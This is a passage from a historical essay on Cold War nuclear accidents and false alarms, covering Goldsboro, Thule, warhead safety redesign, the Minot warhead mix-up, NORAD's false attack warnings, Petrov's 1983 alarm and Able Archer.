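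Two decisions of the late 1950s made crashes more dangerous. Earlier bombs kept their fissile material apart from the high explosives until the crew armed them, so a crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. The new "sealed-pit" weapons had the material built in, so they were ready to use at once. The Strategic Air Command also began airborne alert, keeping armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), an officer assured President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a sealed-pit weapon "approaches zero". A few months later, a study at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing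 percentages", because a perfectly safe bomb would be useless in a war. This problem is known as the always/never dilemma.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

Shortly after midnight on January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert was returning to Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, after a leak in its right wing had drained 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot was testing his control of the aircraft at 10,000 feet when part of the wing apparently gave way. Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, wrote that five of the eight crew members survived and that they had left all the weapon switches on "safe". As the bomber broke up, it released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

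To use a Mark 39, the crew pulled its safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. Two men in separate positions then set controls that sent a 28-volt signal to an arm/safe switch inside the bomb. The rest was automatic. As the bomb left the aircraft, arming rods slid out and started a low-voltage battery and a timer, and the fall closed a pressure switch. If the arm/safe switch was on "arm", current flowed through it to another switch, which connected a high-voltage battery to the firing unit. The timer started the high-voltage battery after 42 seconds. When the bomb hit the ground, crystals in its nose triggered the firing unit.

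At Goldsboro the twisting of the fuselage pulled out the pins, and the fall carried out most of the other steps.

| Step toward a nuclear explosion | Bomb 1 (parachute opened) | Bomb 2 (fell free) |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods come out | Yes | Yes |
| Low-voltage battery starts | Yes | Yes |
| Timer runs for 42 seconds | Yes | No, only 12 to 15 |
| High-voltage battery starts | Yes | No |
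| Arm/safe switch moves to "arm" | No | Dial only; the contacts never closed |
| Firing unit charges | No | No |
| Impact crushes the nose crystals | Yes | Yes |

The men who dug Bomb 2 out of the mud were alarmed to see the dial on its arm/safe switch pointing to "arm". Sandia's engineers later found that the impact had turned the dial and wrecked the contacts. Even if the switch had been set to "arm", the bomb could not have exploded, because it hit the ground before the timer could start the high-voltage battery.

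Bomb 1 came much closer. Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained and The Guardian published in 2013. Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only the arm/safe switch, which he described as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He found it credible that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could send current down the arming line, and the bomb could then have exploded. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes an internal Sandia film in which engineers mention about 30 incidents where such switches operated by accident. He estimates that an explosion would have spread lethal fallout over nearly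 a thousand square miles.

Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, disagrees, and answers "Not at all" to the question of how close either bomb came to exploding. He points out that a crew had to complete at least 19 steps to arm and drop a bomb, and that three switches, not one, kept current from the firing unit of Bomb 1. He is right about Bomb 2, but his case is weaker for Bomb 1, because a crew follows the 19 steps to arm a bomb on purpose, and a short circuit would bypass them. The two other switches also did not give independent protection. Bickelman found that the pressure-operated switch had already closed during the fall, and the high-voltage switch would have closed by itself once current passed the arm/safe switch.

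In a later reply, Maggelet acknowledged about three dozen accidental "arming" incidents, but said that each time only the switch had moved and the firing unit had stayed uncharged. But those bombs were presumably still on their racks or on the ground. Bomb 1 was falling with both its batteries running, and only that switch had to move to charge its firing unit. "One switch away" is an accurate description of the bomb, but it is little help in estimating the odds of a detonation, because nobody knows how likely a stray current was.

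Sandia's engineers drew different conclusions from the wreckage. Bickelman reported that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner". Two of his colleagues wrote that the lanyard and pins could not be relied on in a crash, and urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that would keep the low-voltage battery from starting while a bomb was on "safe". Officials had approved it a year before the crash, but technicians had not yet modified these two bombs. The military then took unmodified Mark 39s out of service until technicians had fixed them. A few weeks later, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with modified bombs on board, and the low-voltage battery in one of them started anyway. Investigators thought that a short circuit in a cable had probably bypassed the new switch, which made the kind of fault that Jones worried about look less theoretical.

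At a secret meeting in January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that chance, "literally the failure of two wires to cross", had prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. The armed flights still continued for another five years.

### Thule, January 1968

From 1961 one of the alert bombers circled over Thule Air Base in Greenland, where a large radar scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If commanders in the United States lost contact with the radar, they could not tell whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. The bomber's crew could see whether the radar was still standing and report by radio. That job did not require hydrogen bombs, but the Strategic Air Command gave it to an aircraft already on alert and carrying them.

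In 1966 McNamara proposed cutting the alert flights because missiles had taken over much of the bombers' role. The command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. The command kept one of the four over Thule without telling civilian officials, because it thought they had no "need to know". McNamara was apparently unaware of these flights, one of which led to the next accident.

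On January 21, 1968, a spare pilot on the Thule flight put foam cushions on a heating vent before take-off. Hours later the crew were cold, and he opened a valve to draw in hot air from the engines. The cushions caught fire, and smoke soon filled the cockpit. The crew bailed out once they were over the lights of the base, and one of them died. The bomber flew on without them, turned around and crashed on the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosives in all four bombs on board went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

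Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had hit the radar. Headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and with the aircraft watching it at the same moment, just as it would in an attack. Sensors at the base would have reported no nuclear explosion, but they would have reported the same in a surprise strike with conventional weapons. The only other link to Thule was an unreliable undersea cable. The Air Force had put the bomber there so that nobody would mistake a technical fault for an attack, but a crash by the bomber could itself have been mistaken for one.

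A back-up helps only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar's link fails on one day in a hundred and the bomber crashes on one day in ten thousand. If the two events are unrelated, both will happen on the same day about once in a million days. But the bomber circles above the radar and could destroy it in a crash, so the real figure also depends on how often a crashing bomber would hit the station.

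One weakness of this scenario is that the captain declared an emergency by radio 17 minutes before the crash, which gave the controllers at Thule some time to tell headquarters about the fire. Even without that warning, losing one station when the superpowers were not in direct confrontation would more likely have led to a higher alert than to a counterattack. The same loss would have been far more dangerous in October 1962, when a bomber was also flying over Thule.

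Sagan later developed the idea in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, in response to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks. An extra guard may be a thief or a saboteur. Each guard may also take less care because the others are there, and managers who feel well protected may take larger risks.

The military ended airborne alert immediately after the Thule crash. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro. It was also two years after an armed B-52 had collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven men and dropping a bomb in the Mediterranean, where it lay for 80 days. Missiles had made the flights much less useful by 1968, so the Air Force lost little by ending them. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments agreed to notify each other at once of any nuclear weapons accident that might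 start a war. Thule did not get a satellite link until 1974.

### The redesign of the warheads

After Palomares and Thule, safety experts set a new standard. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion should be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, even if some of them were in crashes or fires. Engineers met the standard mainly by changing what it takes to arm a weapon. At Goldsboro, 28 volts from any source might have been enough to arm the bomb. In newer weapons, switches called strong links close only when they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which a crossed wire is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weak links, are designed to fail early in a fire and disable the firing circuit. By 1979 scientists at Los Alamos had also developed an explosive that is much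 harder to set off by accident. The weapons designer Ray Kidder thought it would probably have prevented the conventional explosions at Palomares and Thule.

The older weapons stayed in service. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found that they could not calculate how likely the older weapons were to explode in a severe accident. Senior officials replied that no weapon had ever exploded by accident, so it was acceptable to order more studies and wait for better replacements. This is normalization of deviance, because the officials treated the lack of accidental explosions as evidence that the weapons were safe when nobody could establish that they were. Borrie adds in *A Limit to Safety* that the Air Force wanted to spend its money on new weapons rather than on repairing existing ones.

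In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned in a letter that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. His colleagues took a board covered with burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings for defense officials. Some officials saw this as an attack on their management and became very angry, according to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, that the National Security Archive obtained. Air Force officers had also taken offence when Sandia's engineers called one kind of safety device a "goofproofer", and replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

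Sandia's experts eventually named four weapons as urgent cases. They included the B28, the type of bomb that burned at Thule, and the Genie, the nuclear rocket that F-106 fighters carried during the Cuban crisis. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia review published in 1987 still listed the same four as a concern. Another weapon, a short-range missile carried by B-52s, stayed on alert bombers until 1990. Pentagon and Energy Department officials had avoided questions about its warhead until Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the Washington Post reported the problem. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney then banned the missile from alert bombers in peacetime.

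### Minot, August 2007

On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, on their way to retirement. All 12 should have had dummy warheads, but six still had nuclear ones. NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that nobody in the Air Force noticed for a day and a half.

Official investigators found that a series of checks had failed to catch the mistake. Planners had changed which missiles were to go, but the handlers used an outdated schedule. They collected six missiles from the storage bunker without properly inspecting the warheads, which they could have seen through a small window in each missile. The crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft missed the error, as did the control centre that was supposed to check the missiles against its database. The next morning, the bomber's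 navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads, and signed for 12 unarmed missiles. By then the B-52 had stood on the airfield overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale, where it stood for about nine more hours before a ground crew noticed that some of the missiles looked different.

A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, because the warheads were not armed and had modern safety features. The danger was loss of custody. The people responsible for six nuclear warheads had lost track of them, so a theft might have gone unnoticed for some time. The pilots did not know what they were carrying either, so they might have jettisoned the missiles in an emergency, and rescuers at a crash would not have known to expect plutonium. NTI quotes a former head of US Strategic Command, who had been in the nuclear business since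 1966 and was "not aware of any incident more disturbing".

The failures resemble what Sagan predicted about extra guards. Each check backed up the one before it, so every person in the series could assume that someone else had already looked at the warheads. In 2008 a Defense Science Board task force led by Larry Welch, a retired general who had once run the Strategic Air Command, concluded that attention to nuclear weapons had been declining for more than a decade. Fewer senior officers dealt with the weapons every day, and units had replaced formal tracking procedures with informal ones. Later that year the secretary of defense, Robert Gates, removed the civilian and military heads of the Air Force, after it emerged that parts for nuclear missiles had also gone to Taiwan by mistake.

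### Learning and decay

The best evidence of learning is that no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, although many have burned, fallen or been through other explosions. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a socket into the silo of a Titan II missile and punctured its fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards into a ditch, but the warhead did not detonate. But it was not one of the redesigned weapons, and it was a close relative of the B53 bomb, one of the four that Sandia considered urgent cases. We can't tell from one accident whether the older designs were safer than the engineers feared or the Air Force was lucky.

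The design changes and the end of the alert flights are stronger evidence that the Air Force learned, because they removed hazards instead of relying on people to be careful. Once B-52s stopped flying armed patrols, a wing failure on patrol, like the one over North Carolina, could no longer drop nuclear bombs. Leveson recommends this kind of remedy, and the changes have lasted. But the Air Force deserves less credit because the changes were delayed and much of the pressure for them came from outside it, from Sandia, Congress and the press.

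The argument that care declined over time rests on how people handled the weapons. Attention had begun to slip even before the Cold War ended, according to an Energy Department panel cited by the National Security Archive. The Strategic Air Command also forgot the 1961 accident at Goldsboro, and its official history of 1988 described its alert operation as without incident until 1966. After President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991, crews lost the daily work with live weapons that had kept them in practice. Ending the alert still almost certainly prevented more danger than the 2007 mix-up at Minot created.

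## False attack warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

In October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a satellite and a simulation tape for a missile headed for Florida. By the late 1970s, the Air Force had replaced its improvised radars with satellites, purpose-built radars and a network of computers at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, but the new system still produced false warnings. On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the screens as a real one, and on June 3 and 6, 1980, a failed chip caused false reports of incoming missiles. Such errors are dangerous even when a leader is restrained, because a president who would never start a nuclear war might still order a strike if he believed one had begun.

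### How the warning system worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators on the Armed Services Committee, describes how the system detected missiles. Satellites watched for the heat of a missile's engine just after launch, and radars then tracked the missile itself. Coastal radars could detect a missile launched from a submarine within minutes, and northern radars would detect missiles from Soviet territory several minutes later. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, something that fools a satellite should not show up on radar.

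NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. All three also received the satellite and coastal radar data directly, so officers there could compare NORAD's results with what the sensors had detected.

A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines could have arrived much sooner and destroyed many of the radars and command posts. Bomber crews had to start their engines early or risk losing their aircraft on the ground, so the duty officer in Nebraska had orders to alert them at any sign of an attack.

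Officers at the command posts assessed warnings in three levels of telephone conference. A missile display conference linked the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

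Conferences at the lowest level were frequent. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have been a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and 69 about possible threats, or about one of the latter every two or three days. Most came from real physical events, such as natural sources of heat, or from changes to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, two or three times a year according to NORAD's spokesmen, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

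Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 each led to a threat assessment conference. In the first, at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine's missile would land off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes (*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom 1979). No other radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom added that he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line at once, but they would have had only uncertain data.

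### November 9, 1979

Five weeks later, the screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains why the display was so convincing. It showed a full-scale attack aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and appeared at several command posts at once.

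Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the event to Carter in a secret memo, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and in Nebraska had noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. Brown wrote that officers had firmly judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts this at eight minutes and reports that the test data flowed for three.

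By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that bomber crews manned their aircraft and missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. His account is probably more reliable on the bombers. He had reason to play the event down, but his memo was secret, and after the June 1980 false alarm he readily told Carter that bomber crews had started their engines.

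Engineers were testing software on NORAD's main computer system, the 427M, when a simulated attack passed from the test into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr et al., National Security Archive, 2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

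Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of State Department records. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" that left nobody able to tell what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had read that American leaders knew nothing of the alarm at the time, and complained to Carter that such errors must be ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as propaganda. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took it more seriously, writing that such false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency about handling them".

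### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became secretary of defense. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and to check that the Strategic Air Command was getting its bombers into the air. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

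The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 9, 1979, presumably because Gates blamed exercise tapes. Other details fit June 3, 1980, much better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the display in Nebraska went from 2 missiles to 200 and then added 2,020 more, close to the numbers in the story. A press report on the November alarm, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), placed it in the morning and said that officials had not thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders. Carter's annoyed note is evidence that he, at least, was not notified.

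The normal procedure also would not have reached Brzezinski on either date. A White House table released by the National Security Archive shows that a threat assessment conference brought in only a communications duty officer at the White House, and that the national security adviser was to join only for a missile attack conference. Odom could still have called on his own initiative. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the story may combine Odom's 4 a.m. call in October, the exercise data from November and the numbers from June. If the call took place roughly as described, June 3 is the most likely date. The suspense in the story is harder to believe, because officers at the command posts that night doubted the data within minutes.

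### Test data again, March 1980

In November 1979, Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, during a trial of a new radar on the West Coast, a computer treated a simulated target as real. On March 6, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia caused test data to be sent as real.

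No forces reacted, largely because of the new precautions. NORAD had given users 72 hours' notice of the March 6 test, a general was supervising it, and the command posts were talking on an open line. These precautions made such mistakes much easier to recognize but did not prevent them. A separate test centre, which would keep trial software off the live computers entirely, began limited operation only in September 1980.

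### The failed chip, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 came instead from a failed 46-cent chip in the device that assembled NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continually to check that the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers saw nothing unusual and had no way to see what their equipment was sending.

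A false missile warning lasting six seconds on May 28 led NORAD to start an investigation but did not cause an alert. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what happened on June 3.

| Time after the first false display | Event on June 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
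| Under 2 minutes | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 minutes | The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | The bomber alert ends |

Soon after the first display, officers in Nebraska telephoned NORAD and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts were convinced within minutes that the data were false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. If the faulty chip had sent every post the same plausible attack, only the sensors would have contradicted it.

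The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level automatically triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off but stopped there. This is a small-scale example of tight coupling, because calling the conference led to a launch before anyone stopped the process.

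To find the fault, NORAD ran its system as it had been on June 3. At 3:38 p.m. on June 6 the error came back, and the false counts again went out to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it did not work in time. Odom reported that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that some bomber crews had started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. The cause was a bad chip, not simulated data, but for the second time in seven months, technical work on the live system had set off a real response.

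### What the senators and the auditors found

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to unleashing nuclear war. People had correctly judged that the machines' information was wrong. Hart and Goldwater called the order to start engines prudent, and many more steps, all under senior control, would have had to follow before an attack. They also noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had recognized the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came after a stream of false data. They found it disturbing that the Air Force had divided management of missile warning among four commands, though they found no evidence that this had caused the false alarms.

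The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was harsher. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), it wrote that the failures of November and June were preventable and that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". It traced the alarms to faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings. GAO had already reported wider weaknesses in 1978, when it found NORAD's computers inadequate for its work because the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made it use a standard military model over its protests. NORAD had put off 49 specific requirements for missile warning because it lacked computing capacity. The 427M program was years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget, and the computers still had no uninterruptible power supply.

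The two reports disagreed about the remedy. Hart and Goldwater thought that the rules for buying government computers made the equipment obsolete before it arrived, and they wanted missile warning exempted. The auditors found that the purchase had taken the normal 34 months and that the delays came afterwards, when eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices tried to build one system. The auditors' explanation is better documented, and it means that more money or faster purchasing would not have been enough.

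### Did the safeguards work?

The repairs made in 1979 did not address the cause of the 1980 false warnings, since a ban on careless connections to a test computer does not prevent a chip from failing. Brown told Carter that the new incidents had no link to test procedures. NORAD did not repeat its specific mistake, but in both years its equipment sent an attack warning that no sensor supported, and no automatic check stopped the message.

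The changes after June 1980 came closer to addressing that common weakness. NORAD changed the format of its line checks so that nobody could mistake them for an attack, and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs ordered commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings without such confirmation, according to a Pacific Command history released by the National Security Archive. These rules would also have helped in November 1979. Their drawback, under the always/never dilemma, is that crews who wait for confirmation have less time to escape a real attack.

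There is a strong case that redundancy worked. Designers had given the command posts two kinds of sensor and a direct line to them, and officers used these as intended. Neither Maultsby's glide back to Alaska nor the blocked stairway on B-59 was a designed safeguard. In a memo released by the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable act based on ambiguous computer data.

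That certainty depends on a false computer message never coinciding with a misleading sensor reading. If there were three computer errors a year and 78 worrying detections (the 1979 figure), each lasting ten minutes, and the two were unrelated, they would overlap roughly once a century. Most overlaps would be harmless, because the two would not show the same attack.

Sagan argues that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension could have ended much worse. On March 15, 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one missile's possible path included part of Oregon, which led to another threat assessment conference. If NORAD's chip had failed that evening, the officers who checked the sensors would have found real missiles in the air. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, adds that by the late 1970s American war plans included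 the option of launching missiles before any Soviet warhead landed, which left less time to discover an error.

Sagan also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the organization. NORAD's repair list gives him some support. Four separate groups examined the tarnish on the chip's pins, and all ruled it out as the cause. The message format and the missing checks mattered more, because some part will always fail eventually, but NORAD corrected those too. Odom wrote in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

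Brown was less reassuring in private than in his talking points. He told Carter in June that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The separate test centre, which NORAD had once been unable to afford, cost $16 million. When auditors returned, GAO (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985.

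## Soviet and Russian alarms in 1983 and 1995

The Soviet Union's missile warning network also produced false alarms. On September 26, 1983, its new satellites indicated that American missiles were in flight, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Six weeks later, Soviet forces raised their readiness while NATO rehearsed a nuclear war. In January 1995, Russian radar crews picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a submarine-launched missile. Several specialists on the Soviet side think that none of these events came close to ending the world, though popular accounts say all three almost did.

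Mistakes were especially dangerous in the autumn of 1983. The United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that a Soviet commander called a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes a private conversation in which Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German allies that the Soviet side would have held its fire if it had known the aircraft was an airliner, "but everything pointed in the other direction".

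### A new satellite system and reflected sunlight

The Soviet warning satellites, known as Oko, had infrared sensors that could detect a burning missile engine against dark space but not against the surface of the Earth. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the designers therefore had the satellites view the American missile fields from a very low angle, so that a rising missile would appear just beyond the edge of the Earth with space behind it. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit and had the right view for only about six hours a day. Four satellites could just cover the full day, but the designers planned for up to nine, partly because sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, might otherwise blind every satellite in position to see a launch.

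The satellites were unreliable from the start. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were lost this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military put the system on combat duty in 1982, when seven satellites were working, although the software still had problems. Both satellites launched in the first nine months of 1983 self-destructed, one after less than four months and the other the day after launch.

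Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre outside Moscow. Shortly after midnight, an alarm sounded and the computer reported five Minuteman missiles on their way from the United States. According to Lewis and colleagues, he checked the system and it kept confirming the launches. He doubted the warning because Soviet doctrine held that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not identify the missiles' exhaust trails. In one interview, he recalled telephoning the command after two minutes to say that the alarm was false and the computer had failed. He had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes for confirmation that he was right.

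Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun. The satellites searched for a small, bright source near the edge of the Earth, and sunlight glinting off high clouds could resemble one. Petrov later said this happened only when a satellite was in a certain position under certain atmospheric conditions, which helps explain why testing had not exposed the fault.

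Petrov had good reason to doubt an alarm that showed only a handful of missiles. Suppose the system falsely reports a handful of missiles once a year, the chance of a real attack in a tense year is one in a hundred, and one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles. False alarms of this kind would outnumber real attacks of that size by ten thousand to one. If the computer had reported a thousand missiles, Petrov would have had much less reason to doubt it.

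### What stood between Petrov and a launch order

In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2022), Podvig explains that the computer automatically sent alarms like the one Petrov received up the chain of command. At least three levels of command stood above Serpukhov-15: the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Petrov's telephone call was therefore advice to people who already had the warning. His own account contradicts a popular version, told in the Claremont Review of Books, in which he kept the alarm from his superiors until ground radar showed nothing.

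Podvig's main argument is that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Many people assume that it was prepared to launch its missiles on warning, as the United States was. In his account, a warning could at most lead the General Staff and political leaders to issue a "preliminary command", which would have readied the forces to retaliate. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the 1980s, the military was working toward launching missiles while an attack was still under way, but that plan also required explosions first. Podvig is certain that someone higher up would have recognized the alarm as false.

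Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater. The *Claremont Review* quotes him as saying that the whole Soviet system was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". He believed that top leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to respond.

Podvig has the stronger case, because he describes the steps between an alarm and a launch, whereas Blair was judging how frightened leaders would behave. To start a war, those leaders would have had to abandon their own plan, act on a warning of five missiles, which could not have destroyed their ability to retaliate, and ignore radars that would have shown no missiles. But frightened people do not always follow procedure, as the events aboard B-59 showed, and Podvig is more certain than his evidence justifies. Even he accepts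 that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He praises Petrov for contradicting a computer when the system's designers were proud of having removed human judgment from the assessment.

Some Russian critics give Petrov much less credit. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) calls the episode routine and points out that his interviews were inconsistent about whether he was allowed to use reports from the soldiers watching the monitors, whose seeing no missiles helped him decide in some versions. Vasily Lata, a retired general, said in an interview for the article that the satellites were still on trial, that their data did not yet feed into decisions about retaliation, and that the officers on duty lacked experience. His account is hard to reconcile with Podvig's statement that the system went on combat duty in 1982, although the military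 may have accepted the system formally before it trusted it. The alarm was probably not routine, since according to a semi-official Russian history the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer about it.

### Able Archer and the search for signs of an attack

NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised sending and receiving orders, from November 7 to 11. It came at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When the strikes failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out nuclear attack.

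Similar exercises took place every year, but in this one staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved to alternative war headquarters, and some of them referred to bomber flights as "strikes" over the radio. Earlier in the series, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. American officials kept President Ronald Reagan out of the exercise because they understood that Moscow was nervous.

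Soviet intelligence was looking for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Its leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941, and their own military had used exercises as cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Under a project called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, the KGB and its allies were listing things that might change before such a strike. They proposed to watch for full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, museums sending away their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer would then combine the reports.

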